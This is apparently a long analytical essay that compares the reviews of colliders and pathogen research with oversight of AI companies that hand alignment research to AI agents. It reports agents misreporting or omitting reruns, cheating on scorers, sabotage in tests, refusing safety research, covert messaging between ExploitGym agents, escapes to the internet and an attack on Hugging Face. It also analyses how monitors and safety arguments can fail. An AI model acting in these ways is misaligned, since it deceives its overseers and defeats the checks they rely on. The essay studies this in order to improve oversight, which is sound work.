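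The same trick turned up in a harder test by the research group Epoch AI, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a new training technique. Epoch compared the results with a recently published human technique that the models had never seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both reran nearly identical training until luck improved their scores, and both recognized in their reasoning that this was misleading. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Two newer models could not fully match the published technique either, even though they had probably learned about it in training.

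Kirgis and colleagues tested more open-ended research. They gave agents running on Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing power for experiments. The papers' authors graded the results as if for a conference, and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and answered criticism mostly by adding caveats. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways when it tried one of the questions.

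So far, agents do best when somebody else has decided what counts as success. In Chen and colleagues' trial, agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) seems to conflict with this, since it found that people still play a pivotal role in forming ideas, but its task was to create a benchmark, whereas Chen and colleagues had supplied the benchmarks. The agents in the later study were also poor at locating reward hacks, where a system exploits the scoring instead of doing the job. In a contest run by the company Prime Intellect to train a small language model in fewer steps, the strongest agents did much better than the rest, but none found a fundamentally new method. Owen and Bye stress how fast the models are improving, so these weaknesses may not last.

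### Carlsmith's case and the sceptics' reply

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2025 that people have "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, was also clear that there are many ways to fail. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some alignment research is much easier to evaluate than the rest, because researchers can test it by experiment or check it with formal methods such as mathematical proof.
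2. Developers can automate that part first, and so do an enormous amount of it.
3. The results would include better ways to supervise AI systems, to see what is going on inside them, and to predict how their training will carry over to new situations.
4. Developers could use those tools to automate the remainder safely. Carlsmith calls this remainder conceptual research. It includes questions that no experiment settles directly, such as whether a whole approach to alignment would still work on a far more capable system.

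The plan requires AI systems that are about as good at alignment research as the best people and that researchers can trust to do it. Somebody must therefore be able to evaluate the work, and the systems must not sabotage it or deliberately hold back. The plan does not require anyone to know in advance how to align a superintelligence.

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested four models for sabotage as coding assistants inside an AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) reports no confirmed sabotage of safety research, although two of the models often refused to take part in the research. In later tests, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage at roughly twice the rate of Opus 4.6, and that its outputs were more likely to misrepresent its reasoning. Opus 4.7 did not appear to share these tendencies. Because the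 tests covered a limited number of scenarios, they are better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out.

Bowkis and colleagues reply that the plan could fail even if no system sabotages anything. Alignment research is full of what they call fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is unreliable. An agent can make a mistake on such a task, and the people checking its work may miss it. If the company combines many such results into a safety assessment, the assessment may be "compelling but catastrophically misleading", and the company may deploy a dangerous system in good faith.

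Carlsmith also treats evaluation as a central difficulty. The two sides disagree about whether progress on the easy part will make the hard part checkable. Suppose that agents develop a method for supervising AI systems, and that it works well on a thousand problems whose answers people know. More problems with known answers cannot settle whether the method will also work on problems nobody can solve. Someone has to argue that the two kinds of problem are alike in the relevant ways, and making that argument is itself conceptual research.

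A LessWrong commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* raised a related worry that capability research may be easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work on alignment. Companies can ultimately judge capability work by objective measures such as revenue, and they can try again when it fails. Alignment work depends on fallible human judgement, and one failure might be permanent.

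Carlsmith's defenders can answer that human researchers face the same fuzzy questions and also make mistakes. Refusing to use AI would leave people working on those questions at the old speed while everything else accelerated. This is a good reason to automate some of the work, but it does not show that anyone should rely on the results. Chen and colleagues' trial supports the first two steps of Carlsmith's argument, at least for faults that benchmarks already measure, but no trial has yet tested the fourth. The failures that Kirgis and colleagues saw are a little reassuring for now, since the original authors easily recognised bad work. But a more capable agent might write a paper that satisfies such reviewers even if its conclusions are wrong.

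### Which parts can people check for themselves?

| Question | Can people check it without trusting the system that did the work? | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Does a training method reduce a known fault? | Yes, by repeating the training and using tests the agents never saw | Whether the tests resemble real use |
| Is a mathematical proof valid? | Yes, with a program that verifies every step | Whether the theorem's assumptions fit the real system |
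| Did the agents cheat? | Partly, by reading their code and records | Cheating that leaves no recognisable trace |
| Does a method of supervision work on tasks too hard for people? | Only indirectly, on tasks with known answers | Whether the results carry over |
| Which faults should researchers look for? | No, beyond asking other experts | Faults that nobody has yet imagined or measured |
| Does all the evidence together show that the next system is safe? | No, short of relying on the system | Most of what a reviewer wants to know |

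The first row covers most of what agents have done well so far. Even there, keeping the checks independent takes some effort. Chen and colleagues safeguarded the unseen benchmark by keeping it out of the agents' reach, but the monitor that approved each method was Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents. If its training had left it with a blind spot, the agents and the monitor would probably share it, and the second check would add much less than it seemed to. The same problem arises when two safety arguments share an assumption.

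Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem in the fifth row. If a fault is new, or was so minor in weaker models that nobody built a benchmark for it, agents have nothing to optimise against. They propose training a model to predict which faults will appear in the next generation, using what researchers knew about earlier ones. That might help with faults that develop gradually, but the model would have little to learn from if a fault first appeared in a new kind of system.

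### Where the comparison holds

AI companies, like CERN, hold most of the relevant expertise. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic, but it could not freely examine the company's internal systems or unreleased models. Outsiders can still find weaknesses in what a developer shows them, much as Kent did with the Brookhaven safety case. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey it cited was weak evidence.

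The possible harm is also worldwide, if Anthropic is right that people could lose control of AI systems that build their own successors. And the harm may come long after the mistake, as it would with a slowly growing black hole. A faulty method of supervision could pass its tests, and a company could then use it to train and assess several later generations of AI. By the time the error mattered, systems that depended on the method might be doing most of the research.

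### Where it breaks down

Cosmic rays had caused collisions like those in the colliders countless times before anyone built the machines. AI systems aligning their successors has no natural precedent, so reviewers have no similar record of survival and must extrapolate from tests and weaker systems. Brookhaven's panel also extrapolated, from an older accelerator, but the theory it used implied that strangelets would be rarer at higher energies. The main fear with AI is that more capable systems will be more dangerous.

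Testing an AI system gives a much weaker bound on risk than astronomy gives for a collider. If a system passes n independent tests that are a fair sample of real use, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, which is 1 in 1,000 after 3,000 clean tests. On some assumptions, the Moon's history gave Brookhaven the equivalent of at least 10¹⁶ trials. Influenza research falls in between, because Lipsitch and Inglesby could estimate the risk from laboratories' records of accidental infections. AI developers do have one advantage over physicists, because small failures are common enough to study. Chen and colleagues could count 39 cases of cheating and study how each one worked, though they could not count the cases their monitor missed.

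Reliance on AI also has no start date, unlike a collider. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated" progress as roughly a doubling of the earlier pace that is plausibly due to AI. Cotra reports that Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but she thought, based on METR's figures, that it already had. METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold. According to FutureSearch, Google's document on its Gemini 4 Argon model lists both of the company's thresholds for automated AI research as not reached. Such disputes may get worse if, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving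 rapidly* (2026), the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

Gradual change gives reviewers several chances to catch a mistake. Plaga wanted CERN to raise the LHC's energy in small steps for much the same reason. But gradual change also makes it hard to recognise the last safe moment to stop. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes how handing research over to AI might seem fine at first and make people complacent, leaving little margin if the work later went wrong. RHIC's upgrades are a modest precedent for gradual change of this kind.

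A more basic difference is that an AI system under review helps to produce the evidence, while a collider's gold nuclei have no part in writing the safety report. Kent could find the flaw in Brookhaven's "comfortable margin of error" because the report was short and he could redo the arithmetic. A reviewer of automated research may face thousands of experiments that agents designed, ran and described, and in the trials, agents have already left out facts that would spoil a result. An AI system may also behave differently when it suspects a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor such systems are weakening.

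Finally, several competing companies are doing this work. CERN had no rival that could start a similar collider first, so a delay would have lost it time and money but not its lead. The biologists of 1974 competed for discoveries, but most of the Americans among them depended on the same funder. AI companies also compete for customers and investors, and this already limits what outsiders can check. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about Anthropic, but the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." That may well be true, and withholding the information may even be good for safety if it slows a less careful rival, but readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. Even a perfect review of one company would not cover the others, which might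 gain on it if it stopped to fix what the reviewers had found.

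## Which features of the reviews would carry over?

Much of the outside review of AI companies' own research came after an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether they can break into software. Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but some found a way to leave messages in a shared store of software packages, and they used these messages to look for ways to fool the automated scorer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were not doing alignment research, but OpenAI's response includes early versions of several features of the older reviews.

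### A halt with conditions for ending it

A halt is more useful if its terms specify what would end it and who decides. The 1974 moratorium covered specific experiments and lasted until a conference had assessed them. The H5N1 researchers waited for unspecified authorities, and eventually decided for themselves that enough countries were ready for the work to resume.

OpenAI has recently halted work several times. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models it planned to release. The company kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment" from smaller ones. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most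 capable models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that training resumed in October, after OpenAI had tightened security and barred internet access during training.

An outsider with access could check the security conditions. The alignment condition was much vaguer, because OpenAI did not say how much evidence would be enough. It was also up to OpenAI to decide whether the condition was met.

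A halt in automated alignment research might cover a single task, such as letting agents judge whether the next model is safe, until people have a way to check those judgements. Unlike stopping a collider, halting this work could make another risk worse, because the work is meant to reduce a danger. If a company stopped its alignment agents but let its capability agents continue, its models would grow stronger while research on controlling them slowed. The halt therefore has to include the capability work that relies on the alignment results. OpenAI at least put safety and alignment work first when it began moving jobs to more secure systems in August.

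Competition makes any such promise fragile. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes company policies that set conditions for halting development. Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded the company's ability to control them, but it weakened that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By August all the leading companies had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown and mandatory safety rules in a post described in Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026). Berg's group won compliance with a letter, but it was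 asking colleagues to postpone a few experiments, whereas AI companies would give up revenue and possibly their lead.

### Limits that change with the evidence

At Asilomar, biologists matched containment to the estimated danger, and NIH relaxed the rules as the evidence improved. Anthropic adopted the idea of matching precautions to danger in 2023, when it modelled its "AI Safety Levels" loosely on the biosafety levels of pathogen laboratories. OpenAI reserves its strictest security for cyber work and for Astra, a model that may be capable of very serious cyberattacks. On 7 August, when OpenAI judged that Astra may have this capability, it extended monitoring to every use of the model with tools. This change is a useful example of tightening a limit, because the recombinant DNA rules only loosened after 1976.

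The limits on delegated research could depend on how well people can check the results. A company might use routine monitoring when agents devise training methods against known faults, because people can check those results themselves. If agents choose which faults to look for, people could draw up their own list independently and compare the two. People would still decide for themselves whether the evidence as a whole shows that the next model is safe.

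Loosening limits based on earlier results would work less well than it did in biology. The K-12 strain stayed much the same for decades, so biologists could apply what they learned about it to later experiments. Companies replace their models every few months, and one model's good behaviour is limited evidence about the next. If a company loosens a limit for one model, it should restore the limit for the next model until someone has tested that model too.

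Unlike bacteria, an agent can also search for gaps in its containment and defeat several barriers through one weakness. The ExploitGym agents found the one service that connected their separate environments. OpenAI has since redesigned its controls so that a single breach should not give access to the internet, but the configuration error in September shows how hard that is to achieve.

### A risk threshold agreed beforehand

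The reviewers in the four main cases never set an acceptable level of risk in advance. Kent thought they should have, and warned that if scientists call a risk fairly low without comparing it with an existing limit, the public may reasonably suspect them of defending a decision they have already made.

AI companies do set thresholds beforehand, but these describe what a model can do. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a rough doubling in the pace of progress. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined the highest level of self-improvement partly as achieving a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Companies use these thresholds to decide when to strengthen their safeguards, but the thresholds don't specify how large a chance of disaster would be tolerable once those safeguards are in place.

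*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". Companies that write them will need someone to decide what counts as acceptably safe.

A limit like one in a billion would be useless at present, because no company could run enough tests to show that it had met the limit. But a company could commit to limits on things it can count. Suppose it announced before a trial that it would not delegate a task if agents cheated in more than 1 in 1,000 runs. The agents in Chen and colleagues' trial cheated in 2.4% of runs and would have failed. With the limit already public, the company could not decide afterwards that 2.4% was good enough.

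Passing would still not prove much, since agents that had learned to hide their cheating would also pass. Kent did not expect everyone to agree on one number for catastrophic risks, but he thought a range of carefully argued proposals would be valuable. A company could publish its own proposal without waiting for a government or a rival.

### Several independent arguments

Giddings and Mangano made the LHC's safety case stronger by finding an argument that would hold even if black holes did not evaporate. OpenAI has started to divide its own case into parts. In November it agreed that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, would examine four claims, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

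- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not produce it.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If they did attempt it, the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These four reasons for confidence are only partly separate, because the third relies heavily on the last. If models can hide their reasoning, a clean record of internal use may only mean that nobody noticed anything. The second claim has the same weakness to a lesser degree. The claim about training is more independent, because an assessor can check what the company rewarded.

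An example shows how much a shared assumption can matter. All the numbers in it are invented. A company wants agents to spend six months devising and testing training methods against known faults in its next model. It puts the chance of disaster at one in a million, because the agents sabotaged nothing in thousands of tests. An outside reader gives this argument a 5% chance of a serious flaw, and thinks that a flawed argument would leave a 1 in 500 chance of disaster. By the formula that Ord and colleagues use for argument failure,

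P(X) = 10⁻⁶ × 0.95 + 0.002 × 0.05 ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁴,

or about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the company's figure.

The company now adds a second argument, that its monitors saw no sabotage when it used the agents internally. This argument also has a 5% chance of being flawed and, if sound, would also limit the risk to one in a million. If the two were independent, both would fail with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. But both assume that an agent planning sabotage would reveal the plan in its written reasoning. The reader gives a 3% chance that this is wrong, in which case both arguments fail. If it is right, each still has about a 2.06% chance of failing for a reason of its own, which keeps its total at 5%. The chance that both fail is then

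0.03 + 0.97 × 0.0206² ≈ 0.0304.

| What the company offers | Chance that every argument fails | Total risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 5% | 101 in a million |
| Tests and monitoring, if independent | 0.25% | 6 in a million |
| Tests and monitoring, with the shared assumption | 3.04% | 62 in a million |
| The same, plus a third argument that also shares it | 3.00% | 61 in a million |
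| Tests and monitoring, after research reduces the chance that the assumption is wrong to 0.3% | 0.34% | 8 in a million |

The second argument would remove 94% of the risk if it were independent, but it removes only about 40%. A third argument of the same kind would remove almost no more risk, so the company should focus on testing the assumption.

The example probably understates the company's risk. If agents can hide their reasoning, the arguments fail and sabotage becomes easier, so the chance of disaster may be well above 1 in 500. The LHC did not have this problem, because a mistake about white dwarfs would not have made black holes more dangerous. Even the original figure of one in a million would mean 8,000 expected deaths if the disaster killed all 8 billion people.

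### A paid opposing team

Brookhaven asked a single panel to argue for safety and to look for flaws, and an outsider found the most embarrassing flaw. An opposing team for automated alignment research would need both to attack the models and to examine the argument that they are safe. AI companies already let people attack their models, and METR recently stress-tested OpenAI's monitors and expects to do so again. But a team that attacks a model may never examine the argument that it is safe. METR's May review of Anthropic's report did examine such an argument.

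It would also have far more to read than Kent did. After the July incident, METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. It gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under an innocent description, and Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. METR never caught Sol lying in its analysis, but could not rule it out.

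If the opposing team uses the company's model to check that model itself, both sides share the assumption that it can be trusted. The team could use another developer's model to read the records, though a company may refuse to send its secrets to a rival. An open-weight model, which the team can run on its own machines, would avoid that problem but might be less capable.

Funding is a further difficulty. METR takes no payment from OpenAI for such work, although it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models in this case. Refusing payment helps protect METR's independence, but an unpaid team may have to stay small. Three people did this investigation, in six days on site. A company could pay for a larger team, but that team might be lenient in the hope of another contract. Payment from a third party would help, as would a contract, signed before anyone knows the findings, that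 fixes the fee and the team's right to publish.

### Reviewers without a stake

Most of the collider and influenza reviewers belonged to the field they were reviewing. Independent AI evaluators have a different stake, because they need companies to give them access again. METR wrote that a report like its own might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. It said this possibility had affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions.

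By METR's own account, it is under pressure to keep OpenAI's goodwill, because its future access depends on it. One commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, argued that the report should therefore not be called independent. This goes too far, since METR published plenty that was unflattering to OpenAI and explained the limits of its work. The rules for the November programme, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, but such rules usually deal with individuals' jobs and investments and do little to reduce the pressure on an organisation that needs to be invited back.

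Reviewers also need to talk to the people who did the work, who may know about failed experiments or doubts that aren't in any document. METR spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. About a month after METR published its report, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

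OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It told Forlini there was a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, quotes OpenAI's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three dispute this account. Korbak says the company told him, though not in writing, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email, which it had given her for recruiting and which she had asked it to remove. Balesni believes they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking concerns about Astra to the press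 and said they feared OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors much less access.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not said publicly what the three did. A company has legitimate secrets, and an employee can mishandle them while talking to a reviewer. But whichever account is right, employees may tell future reviewers less if they do not know which disclosures could get them fired. Written rules about what they are allowed to discuss would protect them and make a breach easier to prove.

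The November terms cover part of this. Apollo may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The confirmation rule keeps a careless remark from becoming a published finding, but it also lets OpenAI block publication of testimony that no document supports.

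### Publication of the full argument

Kent could correct Brookhaven's report because the laboratory had put it online. METR's readers have less evidence to check, because OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report included more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. Apollo's terms are somewhat better because OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, though it may still ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion.

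Some secrecy is sensible because the full records might help attackers or less careful rivals. OpenAI's programme is a small version of the restricted sharing that WHO's participants considered for the H5N1 papers. A few approved people see unpublished material and report conclusions that everyone else has to take on trust.

A company could still publish more of its reasoning without revealing how it trains its models. It could list its claims, the assumptions behind each one, and the evidence that would lead it to revise them. Kent needed little more than that to find Brookhaven's mistake.

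OpenAI also wants its assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That is standard for a security hole that others could exploit, but it makes less sense for a flaw in a safety argument, because the company might keep relying on the argument while the public is unaware of the flaw.

### Renewed approval when the argument changes

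Brookhaven apparently did not seek new authorisation when its panel changed the argument. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposes a stricter rule, that companies be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable). OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration for now, and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

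When a company delegates research to AI agents, its safety argument can change even if the task does not. The company might first argue that its agents are too weak to sabotage research unnoticed, and a year later, with stronger agents, that its monitors would catch them. The conclusion is the same, as it was when CERN moved from one argument about black holes to the next. But the new argument depends on evidence about monitors that the first reviewers had no reason to request, so the original approval should lapse.

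A practical difficulty is that a company largely approves its own internal research, so it has no outside approver to go back to. The law has begun to cover some of this work. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, internal models that might circumvent oversight. Such circumvention is one of the main dangers in delegated research, but the framework describes OpenAI's own procedures and does not require the company to wait for outside approval.

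### A convenor other than the laboratory

The directors of Brookhaven and CERN chose who would review their machines. OpenAI similarly chose METR to review the July incident, and it set the dates that METR could examine. METR answered seven agreed questions, and the scope excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the company's plans to prevent a recurrence. OpenAI invited METR back twice and gave it much fuller data, which METR says greatly improved the report. But METR could not extend its review to the later break-in, even if it thought that subject was more important.

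METR has asked companies to log such incidents and to open the most serious to independent investigation, or at least independent review, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. Many safety researchers told NPR that the programme that followed in November falls far short of that (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It will have more freedom than it had in the summer and will set its own priorities within the agreed access, though OpenAI chose the run and the assessors.

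The existing international arrangements cannot make a company show its evidence before it delegates research to its models. The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarises the evidence about AI's risks for governments and does not recommend policies. The UN General Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI in 2025 with a similar task. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. A convenor could use the two expert groups' work to decide what to ask, and the channel might help after an accident.

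A government could convene the review, as the Cambridge council did for recombinant DNA, and choose reviewers with no tie to the company. But it might have its own stake in the result. NIH funded the H5N1 experiments and then organised their review, and a government that wants its country to lead in AI might also prefer a reassuring answer. It should therefore publish the question it sets the reviewers and why it chose each one.

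### Who has used these cases as models for AI?

Asilomar is the most popular precedent. AI researchers met at the same conference centre in 2017 and drew up a set of principles. The Harvard International Review says the choice of venue was no coincidence. It cites the 1975 meeting as evidence that oversight and innovation can coexist, and recommends "speed bumps" for AI rather than a complete pause. It also calls for strong government regulation, because the biologists acted partly to avoid legislation and most AI developers work for private companies with their own commercial interests. It adds that AI development appeared to speed up after an open letter calling for a moratorium gathered more than 30,000 signatures. Hurlbut's objection to Asilomar would also apply, because the experts who call such a meeting decide which possible futures the public gets to debate.

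People who call for a "CERN for AI", as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus did in 2017, usually mean an international laboratory that pools money and talent as CERN does. The proposal doesn't involve CERN's safety reviews. Pathogen rules have influenced AI safety practice more directly, through Anthropic's safety levels.

OpenAI takes aviation and nuclear power as models for safety cases, and one of the LessWrong commenters wanted AI investigators to have the same access as the US officials who investigate air accidents. These are good models for incidents like the one in July, which people can survive and learn from. Aviation became safe largely because people investigated crashes. The collider reviews are a closer precedent for a failure that nobody could recover from, because the physicists had to judge the argument before there was any accident to investigate.
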